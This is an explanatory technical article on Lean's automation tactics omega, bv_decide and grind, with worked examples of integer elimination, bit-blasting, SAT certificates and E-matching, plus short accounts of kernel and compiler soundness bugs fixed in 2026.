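# Proof automation in Lean: the omega, bv_decide and grind tactics

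## How Lean checks proofs, and how omega settles integer arithmetic

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant developed by the Lean FRO, a nonprofit. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a program checks the proof down to the rules of logic. Mathematicians use Lean to formalize theorems, and software engineers use it to show that programs meet their specifications. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math", and adds that such a proof has so many steps that a computer generally does the work.

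Most of those steps are routine. A textbook wouldn't explain why y is at least 2 whenever x + y ≥ 3 and x ≤ 1, but a formal proof has to justify it. Lean comes with three tools that find such justifications automatically: omega for arithmetic on whole numbers, bv_decide for the fixed-width numbers in a processor's registers, and grind for problems that mix several kinds of reasoning.

### Search and checking

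A small theorem can show how a Lean proof works. It states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that construct all or part of a proof. Tactics act on goals, and a goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. Here the proof starts with one goal, q ∧ p, and one hypothesis, h, which is a proof of p ∧ q. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller ones, q and p, and the `exact` lines prove them with the right and left halves of h.

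As the tactics run, they build a proof term, which is the complete proof, in this case the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩. Lean treats every proposition as a type and every proof as an object of that type, so checking this proof means checking that the pair has type q ∧ p. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every finished proof this way. A pair in the wrong order would have type p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it.

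The kernel checks a proof term the same way regardless of how a tactic found it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes this principle in *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* (2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, as a separation between complex, untrusted proof search and simple, trusted proof checking. A tactic may guess, follow heuristics or contain bugs. If it goes wrong, it either finds nothing or produces a term that the kernel rejects. The arithmetic tactic omega fits this pattern exactly, while bv_decide requires some trust beyond the kernel.

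The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, of 28 July 2026, describe a bug through which a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. In September, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0, the developers fixed three more ways to prove False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Those three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter much less to someone checking their own proof than to someone checking a stranger's.

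The developers have responded by repairing the kernel and adding others. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a whole project and can run it through four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of False, though a bug in the compiler that built it could still let one through. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

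### How omega reaches a contradiction

The tactic omega proves statements in linear integer arithmetic, which are statements about whole numbers that use only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. This includes 3x + 2y ≤ 7 but not xy ≤ 7. The tactic closely follows the omega test, an algorithm that William Pugh published in 1991 for use in compilers. De Moura's Stanford slides call omega a variant of Cooper's algorithm, a different method for the same arithmetic. The source documentation is a better guide on this point because it names Pugh's test and sets out the steps.

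omega works by contradiction. It assumes the opposite of the goal, adds that to the hypotheses, and tries to show that they cannot all hold. To prove y ≥ 2 it assumes y < 2. If the goal is x ≠ y, it assumes x = y.

The omega tactic then translates everything into equations and inequalities between integers. A strict inequality x > y becomes x ≥ y + 1, which means the same for whole numbers but not for fractions. A natural number becomes an integer n with the extra fact n ≥ 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. According to Lean's documentation of this stage, omega replaces each natural-number subtraction a − b with a new unknown t and records that either b ≤ a and t = a − b, or a < b and t = 0.

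The tactic handles division and remainder the same way. For x / m, where m is a positive constant, omega introduces an unknown α with 0 ≤ x − mα ≤ m − 1, so α is the quotient rounded down. The remainder is then x − mα, and "k divides x" becomes an equation stating that the remainder of x divided by k is 0. If omega cannot break an expression down further, as with a product of two variables, it treats the expression as an opaque unknown, called an atom.

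Next, omega simplifies the constraints. Since the unknowns are integers, it can divide each constraint by the greatest common divisor of its coefficients and round the constant, so 2x ≤ 5 becomes x ≤ 2. This removes only fractional solutions.

The equation 2x + 1 = 2y has no integer solutions because an odd number is never even, and omega can show this by rounding alone. It can treat the equation as a pair of bounds, −1 ≤ 2x − 2y ≤ −1, and divide by 2 to get −½ ≤ x − y ≤ −½. Since x − y is an integer, the lower bound rounds up to 0 and the upper bound rounds down to −1, and no number is both at least 0 and at most −1.

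omega solves the remaining equations before it touches the inequalities. If a variable has coefficient 1 or −1, omega solves for it and substitutes the result everywhere else. In 3x + 5y = 1 no variable does, and here the algorithm brings in an extra variable to make the coefficients smaller. It takes the smallest coefficient, 3, adds 1 to get the modulus 4, and replaces each number in 3x + 5y − 1 = 0 with its remainder modulo 4, choosing remainders between −2 and 1. The result must be a multiple of 4, so −x + y − 1 = 4α for some integer α. Now x has coefficient −1, and omega can substitute x = y − 1 − 4α into the original equation. After division by 4 this leaves 2y − 3α = 1, whose smallest coefficient is 2. One more round produces an equation with a coefficient of 1.

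That leaves the inequalities. omega removes their variables one at a time by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Every inequality that contains x gives either a lower bound, f ≤ cx, or an upper bound, c′x ≤ f′, where c and c′ are positive constants and x does not occur in f or f′. Multiplying the lower bound by c′ and the upper bound by c gives

c′f ≤ cc′x ≤ cf′,

and therefore c′f ≤ cf′, which no longer contains x. omega derives this consequence for every pair of a lower and an upper bound and then drops the inequalities that contain x. Five lower bounds and four upper bounds would yield twenty new inequalities, so the choice of variable matters. Lean's documentation of the core algorithm gives preference to eliminations that add no inequalities or lose no information, and breaks ties by the number of inequalities added.

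The example from the start of the section takes one elimination step. The hypotheses are x + y ≥ 3 and x ≤ 1, and the negated goal is y ≤ 1. The lower bound on x is 3 − y and the upper bound is 1, so eliminating x gives 3 − y ≤ 1, or y ≥ 2. This contradicts y ≤ 1, so omega has proved the goal.

If omega finds no contradiction, it returns to the either/or facts it set aside, such as the two cases of a natural-number subtraction. It splits them one at a time, in the order it encountered them, and looks for a contradiction in both branches. For example, given a ≤ b, it can prove a + (b − a) = b on the natural numbers. In one branch, b − a is ordinary subtraction and the equation holds; the other requires b < a, which the hypothesis rules out. The tactic reuses the solved equations across branches but must eliminate inequalities again in each one, so a goal with many such subtractions can take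 a long time.

As omega searches for a contradiction, it attaches a justification to each constraint, a compact record of the step and the earlier constraints that produced it. Only when two constraints contradict each other does it work back through their justifications and turn them into a proof term. In the example above, the proof can simply add x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 to get x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts x + y ≥ 3.

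This arrangement saves the developers work as well as computing time. They say in the documentation that the procedure for equations always terminates, but they never had to prove this in Lean. Even if the search ran forever, it would not produce a false theorem. The size of the proof terms remains a practical concern. Lean 4.19.0 began storing each omega proof as a separate definition, and the compiled file for one library module shrank from 20 MB to 5 MB.

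### The missing shadows

A decision procedure is an algorithm that always determines whether a statement of a given class is true. Pugh's full omega test is a decision procedure for linear integer arithmetic, but Lean's version is not, because it omits part of the test.

The omission concerns Fourier–Motzkin elimination. When fractions are allowed, the new inequalities have a solution exactly when the old ones do, but with integers the new ones may have a solution when the old ones have none. If the solutions are pictured as a solid body, eliminating x gives the body's shadow on the remaining axes. Where the body is thin, an integer point in the shadow may have no integer point of the body above it.

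Pugh calls the ordinary shadow the "real" shadow, and his test also examines "dark" and "grey" shadows. The dark shadow is the part of the real shadow where the body is thick enough that it must contain an integer. Fourier–Motzkin elimination requires only cf′ − c′f ≥ 0, whereas the dark shadow requires cf′ − c′f ≥ (c − 1)(c′ − 1). The grey shadows cover the thin places, where any integer solution must lie close to a lower bound. They are a finite list of subproblems, each adding an equation cx = f + j for one small whole number j. The original problem has an integer solution exactly when the real shadow has one and either the dark shadow or one of the grey shadows also has one.

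If c or c′ equals 1, then (c − 1)(c′ − 1) is 0, the real and dark shadows coincide, and eliminating the variable doesn't change whether an integer solution exists. omega looks for variables it can eliminate this way. If there are none, it computes the real shadow anyway, and if that has a solution, omega fails, even though the goal may be true.

A problem with two unknowns brings this out:

27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4.

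No integers x and y satisfy both conditions, so a complete procedure would derive a contradiction. The conditions give omega no equation to solve, no common factor to divide by, and no coefficient of 1 or −1. Eliminating x gives 145 ≤ 190y ≤ 425, which rounds to 1 ≤ y ≤ 2. Eliminating y gives 113 ≤ 190x ≤ 457, which rounds to 1 ≤ x ≤ 2. Neither result is a contradiction, and reasoning with fractions alone could never produce one, because the point (1.5, 1.5) satisfies every inequality. These bounds leave four integer points, and none of them satisfies both conditions.

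| x | y | 11x + 13y (27 to 45) | 7x − 9y (−10 to 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | −2 | first value too small |
| 1 | 2 | 37 | −11 | second value too small |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 5 | second value too large |
| 2 | 2 | 48 | −4 | first value too large |

The missing parts of Pugh's test, the dark and grey shadows, would have shown that the constraints have no integer solution. When x is eliminated, the dark shadow requires 190y ≥ 205 and 190y ≤ 365. For integer y, this means y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1, so the dark shadow is empty. The grey shadows then give sixteen subproblems, each with one additional equation, and none of them has a solution.

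The Lean (2025) release notes for version 4.19.0 present this example, under change #7339, as a problem "that omega fails to solve" and that grind proves using its own integer solver, cutsat. That solver does use a method from Cooper's algorithm. The Lean home page now uses a version of the example to advertise grind.

It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. The developers write in their documentation that failures for this reason appear to be relatively rare, but they give no count. This is plausible, since everyday goals about list lengths and array positions tend to have coefficients of 1, for which elimination is exact. The gap does not endanger correctness, because an incomplete tactic only proves fewer true statements, but it does make failures harder to interpret. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, warned in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of the community's discussions,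 that omega can fail without identifying a counterexample.

Omega also fails for reasons unrelated to shadows. Rahman (2025) reported that it could not prove 2^a = 2^a + b − b for natural numbers a and b. The error message gave a "possible counterexample" in which 2^a is at most −1. Omega treated 2^a as an atom and seems to have lacked the fact that it cannot be negative. Without that fact, omega cannot rule out the case in which the subtraction stops at zero. Similarly, omega treats a·b and b·a as two unrelated atoms, so it cannot derive a contradiction from a·b < 0 and b·a > 0.

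### Whether lia is replacing omega

The developers of grind intend its integer solver, cutsat, to replace omega. In the Lean (2025) release notes for version 4.22.0, which introduced grind, they describe cutsat as "superseding omega, with model construction", meaning it can also search for values that satisfy the constraints. Version 4.24.0 added a standalone command for the solver, although Morrison (2025) regretted that there had been no chance to test it thoroughly in Mathlib first.

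That idea now takes the form of the tactic lia, which runs grind with only the integer solver switched on. Until recently, lia could not use the definitions of minimum and maximum, so users had to keep omega or call the whole of grind for goals as simple as min a b ≤ max a b. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, of 10 August, report a fix and describe this as the most common case in which lia could not simply replace omega.

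The changeover from omega to lia is gradual, however. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, retired several older names but not omega, and a sample program in its release notes still finishes its proof with `by omega`. That version also fixed a bug that had made lia and grind produce proofs that the kernel rejected, so lia is still being refined. As of 4.34.0, omega was still a working part of Lean, with lia as its stronger and increasingly practical replacement. The newest stable version on the Lean (2026) release list is 4.36.0, released two feature releases later on 16 November.

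## How bv_decide proves facts about machine words

omega reasons about whole numbers of any size, but a processor stores a number in a fixed count of bits. Such a number is a bitvector, and arithmetic on it wraps around. In eight bits 255 + 1 is 0, so the statement x < x + 1, which omega proves at once for integers, fails when x is 255. Programs also mix arithmetic with operations on individual bits, such as AND, OR and XOR (which gives 1 where its two inputs differ). Linear integer arithmetic has nothing that corresponds to these.

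The tactic bv_decide proves statements of this kind. It arrived with version 4.12 in October 2024, and the Lean (2024) release announcement mentions an early use in LNSym, an AWS project that verifies cryptographic routines written in ARM assembly. A small example looks like this:

```lean
example (a b : BitVec 64) : (a &&& b) + (a ^^^ b) = a ||| b := by
  bv_decide
```

The symbols stand for AND, XOR and OR. Two 64-bit numbers can take 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, too many to check one by one. bv_decide therefore turns the goal into a question about true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula of such variables true or shows that none exist.

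### From a goal to a circuit

Like omega, bv_decide assumes the negation of the goal. In this example, it assumes that the two sides differ for some a and b. It then simplifies all the hypotheses with a large set of rewrite rules. This stage also converts other types, including Lean's fixed-width integers, enumerations, and structures made of supported parts, into bitvectors.

Next, the tactic restates the problem in a small formal language. A Lean function cannot inspect a Lean goal directly, but it can inspect data, so the tactic builds data that represents the formula and proves that the two mean the same thing. Ordinary programs can then process the formula, and theorems about those programs apply to the result. Logicians call this technique proof by reflection.

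Then bv_decide translates the bitvector operations into a logic circuit with one wire per bit, a step called bit-blasting. According to the tactic's documentation, the developers collected the translation methods from existing solvers, including Bitwuzla and Z3, and proved them correct in Lean.

Two bits are enough to show how this works on the example, so let a be a₁a₀ and b be b₁b₀, where a₀ and b₀ are the units bits. The circuit adds u = a AND b to v = a XOR b column by column, as in addition on paper. In the units column, the sum bit is u₀ XOR v₀ and the carry is u₀ AND v₀. The table covers every case for a column that receives no carry.

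| Bit of a | Bit of b | AND | XOR | Carry | Sum bit | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

AND and XOR are never both 1, so the carry is always 0. The second column receives no carry either, so the same table applies to it. In every row the sum bit equals the OR bit, which proves the identity.

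bv_decide doesn't look for an argument like this. It adds a final output to the circuit that is 1 exactly when some sum bit differs from the matching OR bit, and asks the solver whether any input can make that output 1.

The tactic stores the circuit using only AND gates and negations. For example, x XOR y becomes NOT(x AND y) AND NOT(NOT x AND NOT y). A SAT solver takes clauses as input, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The tactic therefore gives each gate its own variable and describes the gate with clauses. A gate g = x AND y needs three: (not g or x), (not g or y), and (g or not x or not y). One more clause requires the final output to be 1.

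### The search and its certificate

Lean comes with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. This kind of solver tries a value for one variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it, then backs up. This method suits problems with an enormous number of cases, on which grind does poorly.

Four clauses make a toy problem:

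1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

Suppose the solver tries p = false. Clause 1 then forces q to be true, and clause 2 fails. The solver therefore adds clause 5, which consists of p alone. Now p must be true, so clause 3 forces q to be true, and clause 4 fails. This failure doesn't depend on a guess, so the clauses have no solution.

CaDiCaL records these steps in an LRAT certificate, which lets a simple checker confirm that a formula has no solution. Each line holds a new clause and the numbers of the clauses that justify it.

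| Number | New clause | Clauses used, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | p | 1, 2 |
| 6 | empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

To check line 5, the checker assumes that p is false and goes through the listed clauses. Clause 1 then requires q, which makes clause 2 false, so p must hold. Line 6 is the empty clause, so the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 gives p, clause 3 then gives q, and together these make clause 4 false. Because the empty clause can never be true, deriving it shows that the original clauses cannot all hold. The checker only has to follow the listed steps, which the solver may have spent minutes finding.

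A variant of the tactic, `bv_decide?`, saves the certificate to a file and replaces itself with `bv_check`, which reads the file and skips the solver. People without a SAT solver can then recheck the proof.

If the clauses have a solution, bv_decide translates it into values for the original variables and shows them to the user as a counterexample. For x < x + 1 in eight bits, the counterexample is x = 255. Because a fixed number of bits has finitely many values, the method can prove or refute any goal made of supported operations, given enough time. By default, the solver stops after ten seconds.

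bv_decide can report a counterexample that cannot occur when the goal contains a function it has no circuit for, because it treats each use of that function as an unrelated variable. In an example from the Lean 4.34 release notes, g is an unknown function and d = a OR b, so g(d) and g(a OR b) must be equal, but bv_decide gives them different values. Since 4.34, users can call bv_decide from within grind, which has already derived this equality and adds it to the SAT problem. Alternatively, an option in Lean's *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.Syntax* makes bv_decide look for counterexamples that give one function two results for the same input, rule them out and run the solver again.

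### Trust in the compiler

A bug in CaDiCaL cannot produce a false theorem. If the solver wrongly reports that no solution exists, its certificate must contain an invalid step, and the checker will reject the certificate. A Lean proof shows that the checker accepts only certificates of formulas without solutions. The weak point is that Lean compiles the checker to machine code for speed, and the kernel does not verify the compiler's output.

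bv_decide could instead turn every step of the certificate into part of a proof term. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) measured both approaches on a related kind of certificate. On a graph problem with 204 constraints, proof terms took 20 seconds and a compiled checker took less than one second. On the next larger problem, with 334 constraints, proof terms exceeded the one-minute limit, while the compiled checker took 1.3 seconds.

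Lean records this extra trust as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. A proof by omega depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, but a proof by bv_decide adds at least one more. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, a theorem with a custom axiom is valid only "relative to the soundness of these axioms".

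Until early 2026, the extra entries were the same for every theorem. A general axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool` stated, in effect, that compiled code gives correct answers, and the kernel called the compiler while checking the proof. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users learned very little from this. Lean programmers can attach faster replacements to functions, and the compiler uses them without proof that they match the originals. Accepting the axiom therefore meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

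Version 4.29 replaced the shared axiom with one named axiom per computation. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), which announced the change, explains that the tactic now runs the computation itself and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom asserting that single result. The axiom's name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, as in `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, and clicking it in the editor leads to the line that created it. The kernel no longer calls the compiler. Users still have to trust the compiler and its extensions for each result, but a false result is easier to trace because its axiom is no longer shared with thousands of other theorems.

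A case from September 2026 shows how such trust can fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a string function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on extreme inputs. One evaluation "proved" that a string was empty and the other that it wasn't, and the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. It used native_decide, a tactic that proves a statement by running compiled code and relies on the same mechanism as bv_decide. The extra axiom was visible in the output of `#print axioms`. The Lean developers fixed both the mismatch and a memory error within five days.

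bv_decide probably leaves less room for this kind of trick. native_decide runs whatever computation the author picks, including one chosen to hit a known mismatch, whereas bv_decide always runs the same checker.

### The kernel bugs fixed in Lean 4.34

Every tactic also depends on the kernel. The three kernel bugs that Selsam found at OpenAI were more serious, because a kernel bug can allow a proof of False that uses no extra axiom. The release notes for Lean 4.34 describe how each one worked.

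One bug was in how the kernel stored past comparisons. The kernel's test for whether two terms are equal never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped terms that had passed. If A had matched B and B had matched C, it accepted A and C as equal, even where the direct test would have failed. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on earlier ones. A crafted input exploited this to build a datatype whose recursion rule computed results of the wrong type. An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of the pairs compared.

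Another bug let a crafted term extract data from a proof. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if two of them could yield different data, Lean would treat that data as equal too. The kernel has a guard against this, but a check that runs before it returned "not a proposition" for a malformed case that it should have rejected.

The remaining bug was a wraparound in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum. The runtime would then free memory still in use, and the attacker could exploit this error to construct a proof of False.

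Independent kernels gave uneven protection. The Rust kernel nanoda rejected both exploits of the comparison bug but accepted the bogus proof that extracted data. The overflow did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime. So checking a stranger's proof with a second kernel helps most when the two kernels share as little as possible.

### How much it can prove

*Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting* (Böving, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes `bv_decide` as the first fully verified bit-blaster designed for interactive use in a proof assistant like Lean. Much of the design is meant to make the tactic fast. The programs that build the circuit update data in place instead of copying it, and Lean can still prove facts about them. The accompanying library covers every bitvector operation in SMT-LIB 2.7, a standard language for SMT solvers, which combine SAT-style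 search with solvers for arithmetic, equality and other theories.

On the full SMT-LIB benchmark set of bitvector problems, bv_decide solved more than CoqQFBV, the best earlier verified bit-blaster, built in the proof assistant Coq. Böving and colleagues also used bv_decide to prove over 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind Clang and Rust. LLVM speeds up programs by rewriting expressions, such as replacing a multiplication by 2 with a shift by one bit, and a wrong rewrite silently breaks the programs it is applied to. Böving and colleagues believe this is the largest machine-checked verification of LLVM rewrites so far. It is a better guide to everyday use than the SMT-LIB result because the statements come from working software.

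*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by January 2026 bv_decide solved 96% of SMT-LIB bitvector problems, against 99% for Bitwuzla, the best unverified solver. bv_decide was further behind the previous summer in SMT-COMP, a public competition. Its *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) cover 10,703 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. No solver in the table below gave a wrong answer.

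| Solver | Solved | Solved, no solution exists | Solved, solution exists | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bv_decide | 8,638 | 4,011 | 4,627 | 5,694 |
| bv_decide-nokernel | 8,862 | 4,149 | 4,713 | 6,049 |
| Bitwuzla | 10,498 | 5,567 | 4,931 | 10,019 |

That is 81% for bv_decide and 98% for Bitwuzla. The competition results aren't quite comparable with de Moura's slides, which use a different set of problems and give no time limit. Some of the difference may also be because the developers made the tactic faster in between. The last column is the most relevant to someone waiting at an editor, and there bv_decide solved 53% and Bitwuzla 94%. The tactic was also weakest on problems without a solution, which correspond to true theorems. The bv_decide-nokernel entry, which judging by its name skips the kernel's check, solved only 224 more problems than the full version, so most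 of the gap to Bitwuzla must come from something other than that check.

According to the Lean (2026) release notes, version 4.29 made bv_decide's certificate checker use much less memory by unpacking one step at a time and discarding clauses after their last use. In version 4.34, a new preprocessor made bv_decide up to six times faster on large problems that need a lot of rewriting.

### Wider words, harder arithmetic and pigeonholes

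The bv_decide tactic needs to know the width, a limit that faster code does not remove. The argument about carries works for any number of bits, but the tactic proves the identity for 64 bits and would need a separate proof for 128. Berger, Zohar and colleagues (2025) point out that such a verification result holds only for the widths given, and study bitvectors whose width is a parameter as an alternative. In Lean, the library by Böving and colleagues includes lemmas and automation for statements about all widths, though a user may have to supply the induction.

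Multiplication is difficult even at a fixed width because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the circuit's size. *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*, by Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, describes a solver that avoids building the whole circuit at the start. It begins with a rough approximation of the difficult operations and adds facts about them only when it finds a candidate solution that gets the arithmetic wrong. bv_decide has a similar option, which tries to finish a proof by matching up multiplications without expanding them into circuits.

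Arithmetic modulo a prime is also difficult, because machine words wrap around at a power of two. This arithmetic matters for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that secret data has a certain property without revealing the data. Systems for these proofs must express bit operations as arithmetic modulo a large prime. For example, the OR of two bits x and y becomes x + y − xy, which is 0 when both are 0 and 1 otherwise.

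Pertseva, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean*, built a tactic called BitModEq that translates such goals into bitvectors and uses bv_decide to prove them. The translation goes through the natural numbers and depends on bounds on the size of each expression. If the tactic can show that xy ≤ x + y, then x + y − xy is never negative and that step doesn't need the prime. Otherwise the tactic has to add the prime and take a remainder, which makes the bitvectors wider and the circuit slower to solve. Pertseva and colleagues wrote their own tactic to prove these bounds because omega and Lean's other general tools often couldn't handle large coefficients.

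BitModEq verified the encoding of OR for numbers of up to 32 bits within five minutes and 8 GB of memory. Under the same limits, cvc5, a leading SMT solver, verified it for up to 3 bits, or 9 if it could assume no overflow. Across the benchmarks, BitModEq solved 19% more problems than the best SMT solvers. The gain comes from a better representation and applies to encodings that imitate bit operations, not to field arithmetic in general.

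The last obstacle is that a certificate can be too long to write down, in which case a faster checker can't help much. Each step in the toy certificate combines clauses by a rule called resolution. The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes, and Szeider recalls a classical theorem by Haken that resolution proofs of this principle grow exponentially with n.

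Counting gives a much shorter proof. With three pigeons and two holes, each pair of a pigeon and a hole gets a variable that is 1 if the pigeon sits in that hole and 0 otherwise. Every pigeon needs a hole, so the variables add up to at least 3, but each hole takes at most one pigeon, so they add up to at most 2. Clauses cannot express such sums directly, but certificates made of inequalities can, and Szeider's PBLean verifies these certificates in Lean. It verified one of about 63,000 lines, for a graph problem, in about three and a half minutes. The only pigeonhole problem Szeider tested was the one with three pigeons and two holes, using a 22-line certificate written by hand, so only theory supports the advantage for larger numbers. Like bv_decide, PBLean runs its main checker as compiled code, so it relies on Lean's compiler being correct.

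## How grind combines several solvers

Many goals require several kinds of reasoning, and the grind tactic is meant for these. For example, proving a fact about an array may require arithmetic to show that an index is in range, a library lemma about writing to arrays, and a chain of equations to connect the two. The omega tactic does not use lemmas about arrays, and bv_decide cannot translate most functions into circuits.

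Kim Morrison and Leonardo de Moura released grind with Lean 4.22 in August 2025. They call it "SMT-inspired" in the title of their system description for IJCAR 2026, an automated reasoning conference. Most of grind's parts come from SMT solvers.

### Facts on a shared whiteboard

Like omega and bv_decide, grind works by contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares the process to work at a whiteboard. Several engines derive new facts from those on the board and add them to it, and each new fact may let another engine derive more.

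The whiteboard is an E-graph, a data structure that groups terms known to be equal. Given a = b and b = c, it puts a, b and c in one group. It also puts propositions known to be true in the group of `True` and those known to be false in the group of `False`. If those two groups merge, grind has found its contradiction.

Before a term enters the E-graph, grind normalizes it so that different ways of writing the same expression become identical. Then it repeats a cycle, which Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, outline. In slightly more detail, the steps are:

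1. Congruence closure merges groups that must be equal. If a = b, then f(a) = f(b) for any function f.
2. Constraint propagation works out truth values. If "p or q" is true and p is false, q must be true.
3. The arithmetic and algebra solvers look for contradictions and send new equalities to the E-graph.
4. E-matching finds useful instances of general lemmas by matching their patterns against the terms in the E-graph.
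5. When nothing new turns up, grind splits into cases, such as x = 0 and x ≠ 0, and continues separately in each.

grind succeeds when every branch ends in a contradiction. It gives up when no step makes progress, or when it reaches a limit such as the maximum number of branches. It builds a proof term for every fact it adds, so users don't have to trust any of the engines.

### How an annotation brings in a lemma

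E-matching relies on library authors to mark the lemmas that grind may use. In this example, adapted from Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics*, the function f adds 1 to a natural number, g subtracts 1, and the lemma gf states that g undoes f.

```lean
def f (n : Nat) := n + 1
def g (n : Nat) := n - 1

@[grind =]
theorem gf {x : Nat} : g (f x) = x := by
  unfold f g; omega

example (a b : Nat) (h : a = f b) : g a = b := by
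  grind
```

With the annotation `[grind =]`, grind uses the left-hand side of the equation, g (f x), as the lemma's pattern. The goal g a = b contains no term of that form, but the hypothesis puts a in the same group as f b, so g a matches the pattern with x = b. grind adds this instance of the lemma, and congruence closure then proves the goal.

| Step | New fact | Groups of equal terms |
|---|---|---|
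| Hypothesis | a = f b | {a, f b}, {b}, {g a} |
| E-matching | g (f b) = b | {a, f b}, {b, g (f b)}, {g a} |
| Congruence closure | g a = g (f b) | {a, f b}, {b, g (f b), g a} |

Now g a and b are in one group, which contradicts the negated goal g a ≠ b.

The choice of pattern affects what grind can prove. Suppose that f b = a and f c = a, and the goal is b = c. With the lemma gf, which states that g (f x) = x, the goal follows by applying g to both sides of f b = f c. But if the lemma's pattern is g (f x), grind never uses it, because g doesn't appear in the problem. The command `grind_pattern gf => f x` makes f x the pattern instead, which lets grind prove the goal. However, grind then creates an instance of the lemma for every term of the form f x, including in proofs that don't need one.

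An author can also require several patterns at once, for example so that grind applies the transitivity of a relation `R` only when both `R x y` and `R y z` are present. The variant `[grind →]` takes the patterns from a lemma's hypotheses, and `[grind ←]` takes them from its conclusion.

New instances can contain new terms that match further lemmas, so the process might never end. To limit it, grind gives each term a generation number. Terms in the original goal have generation 0, and applying a lemma to terms of generation n or lower creates terms of generation n + 1. Users can set the highest generation allowed.

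### Three solvers on one goal

An example from de Moura's Stanford slides needs three solvers. Let a, b and c belong to a commutative ring, a number system in which addition, subtraction and multiplication follow the usual rules. Let f be any function from that ring to the natural numbers. The hypotheses are

a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7,

and the goal is f(a⁴ + b⁴) + f(9 − c⁴) ≠ 1.

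grind assumes that the sum is 1. Its ring solver then derives a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 9. To do this by hand, write s for ab + bc + ca and t for abc. Squaring a + b + c = 3 gives 9 = 5 + 2s, so s = 2. Two standard identities lead to the result:

a³ + b³ + c³ = (a + b + c)(a² + b² + c²) − s(a + b + c) + 3t

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = (a + b + c)(a³ + b³ + c³) − s(a² + b² + c²) + t(a + b + c)

Substituting the numbers into the identity for cubes gives 7 = 15 − 6 + 3t, so 3t = −2. The identity for fourth powers then gives 21 − 10 − 2 = 9. The step from 2s = 4 to s = 2 isn't valid in every ring, so the theorem includes a condition that allows it.

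The ring solver works without such identities by computing a Gröbner basis. It repeatedly combines the polynomial equations to cancel their leading terms until it can mechanically test whether another equation follows from them.

Since a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴, congruence closure derives f(a⁴ + b⁴) = f(9 − c⁴). If n denotes this natural number, the assumption becomes 2n = 1, which the integer solver refutes because 1 is odd.

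The ring solver is also useful for machine arithmetic. In eight-bit arithmetic, for example, (x + 16)(x − 16) = x², because 16 × 16 = 256 wraps around to 0. bv_decide would build multiplication circuits for this, while grind proves it by algebra. In a larger example from *The grind Tactic* (de Moura, 2025), grind takes milliseconds to handle an algebraic constraint from a quantum algebra paper that Morrison co-wrote.

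### An integer solver without omega's gap

The integer solver, lia (originally named cutsat), can prove the integer problem that omega fails to prove. omega eliminates variables, whereas lia tries to find integers that satisfy every constraint, choosing a value for one variable at a time. Suppose it has set x = 1 and a constraint requires 3 to divide 3y + x + 1. No y will work, because 3y + 2 is never a multiple of 3, so lia derives a new constraint, that 3 divides x + 1, and goes back to choose a different x.

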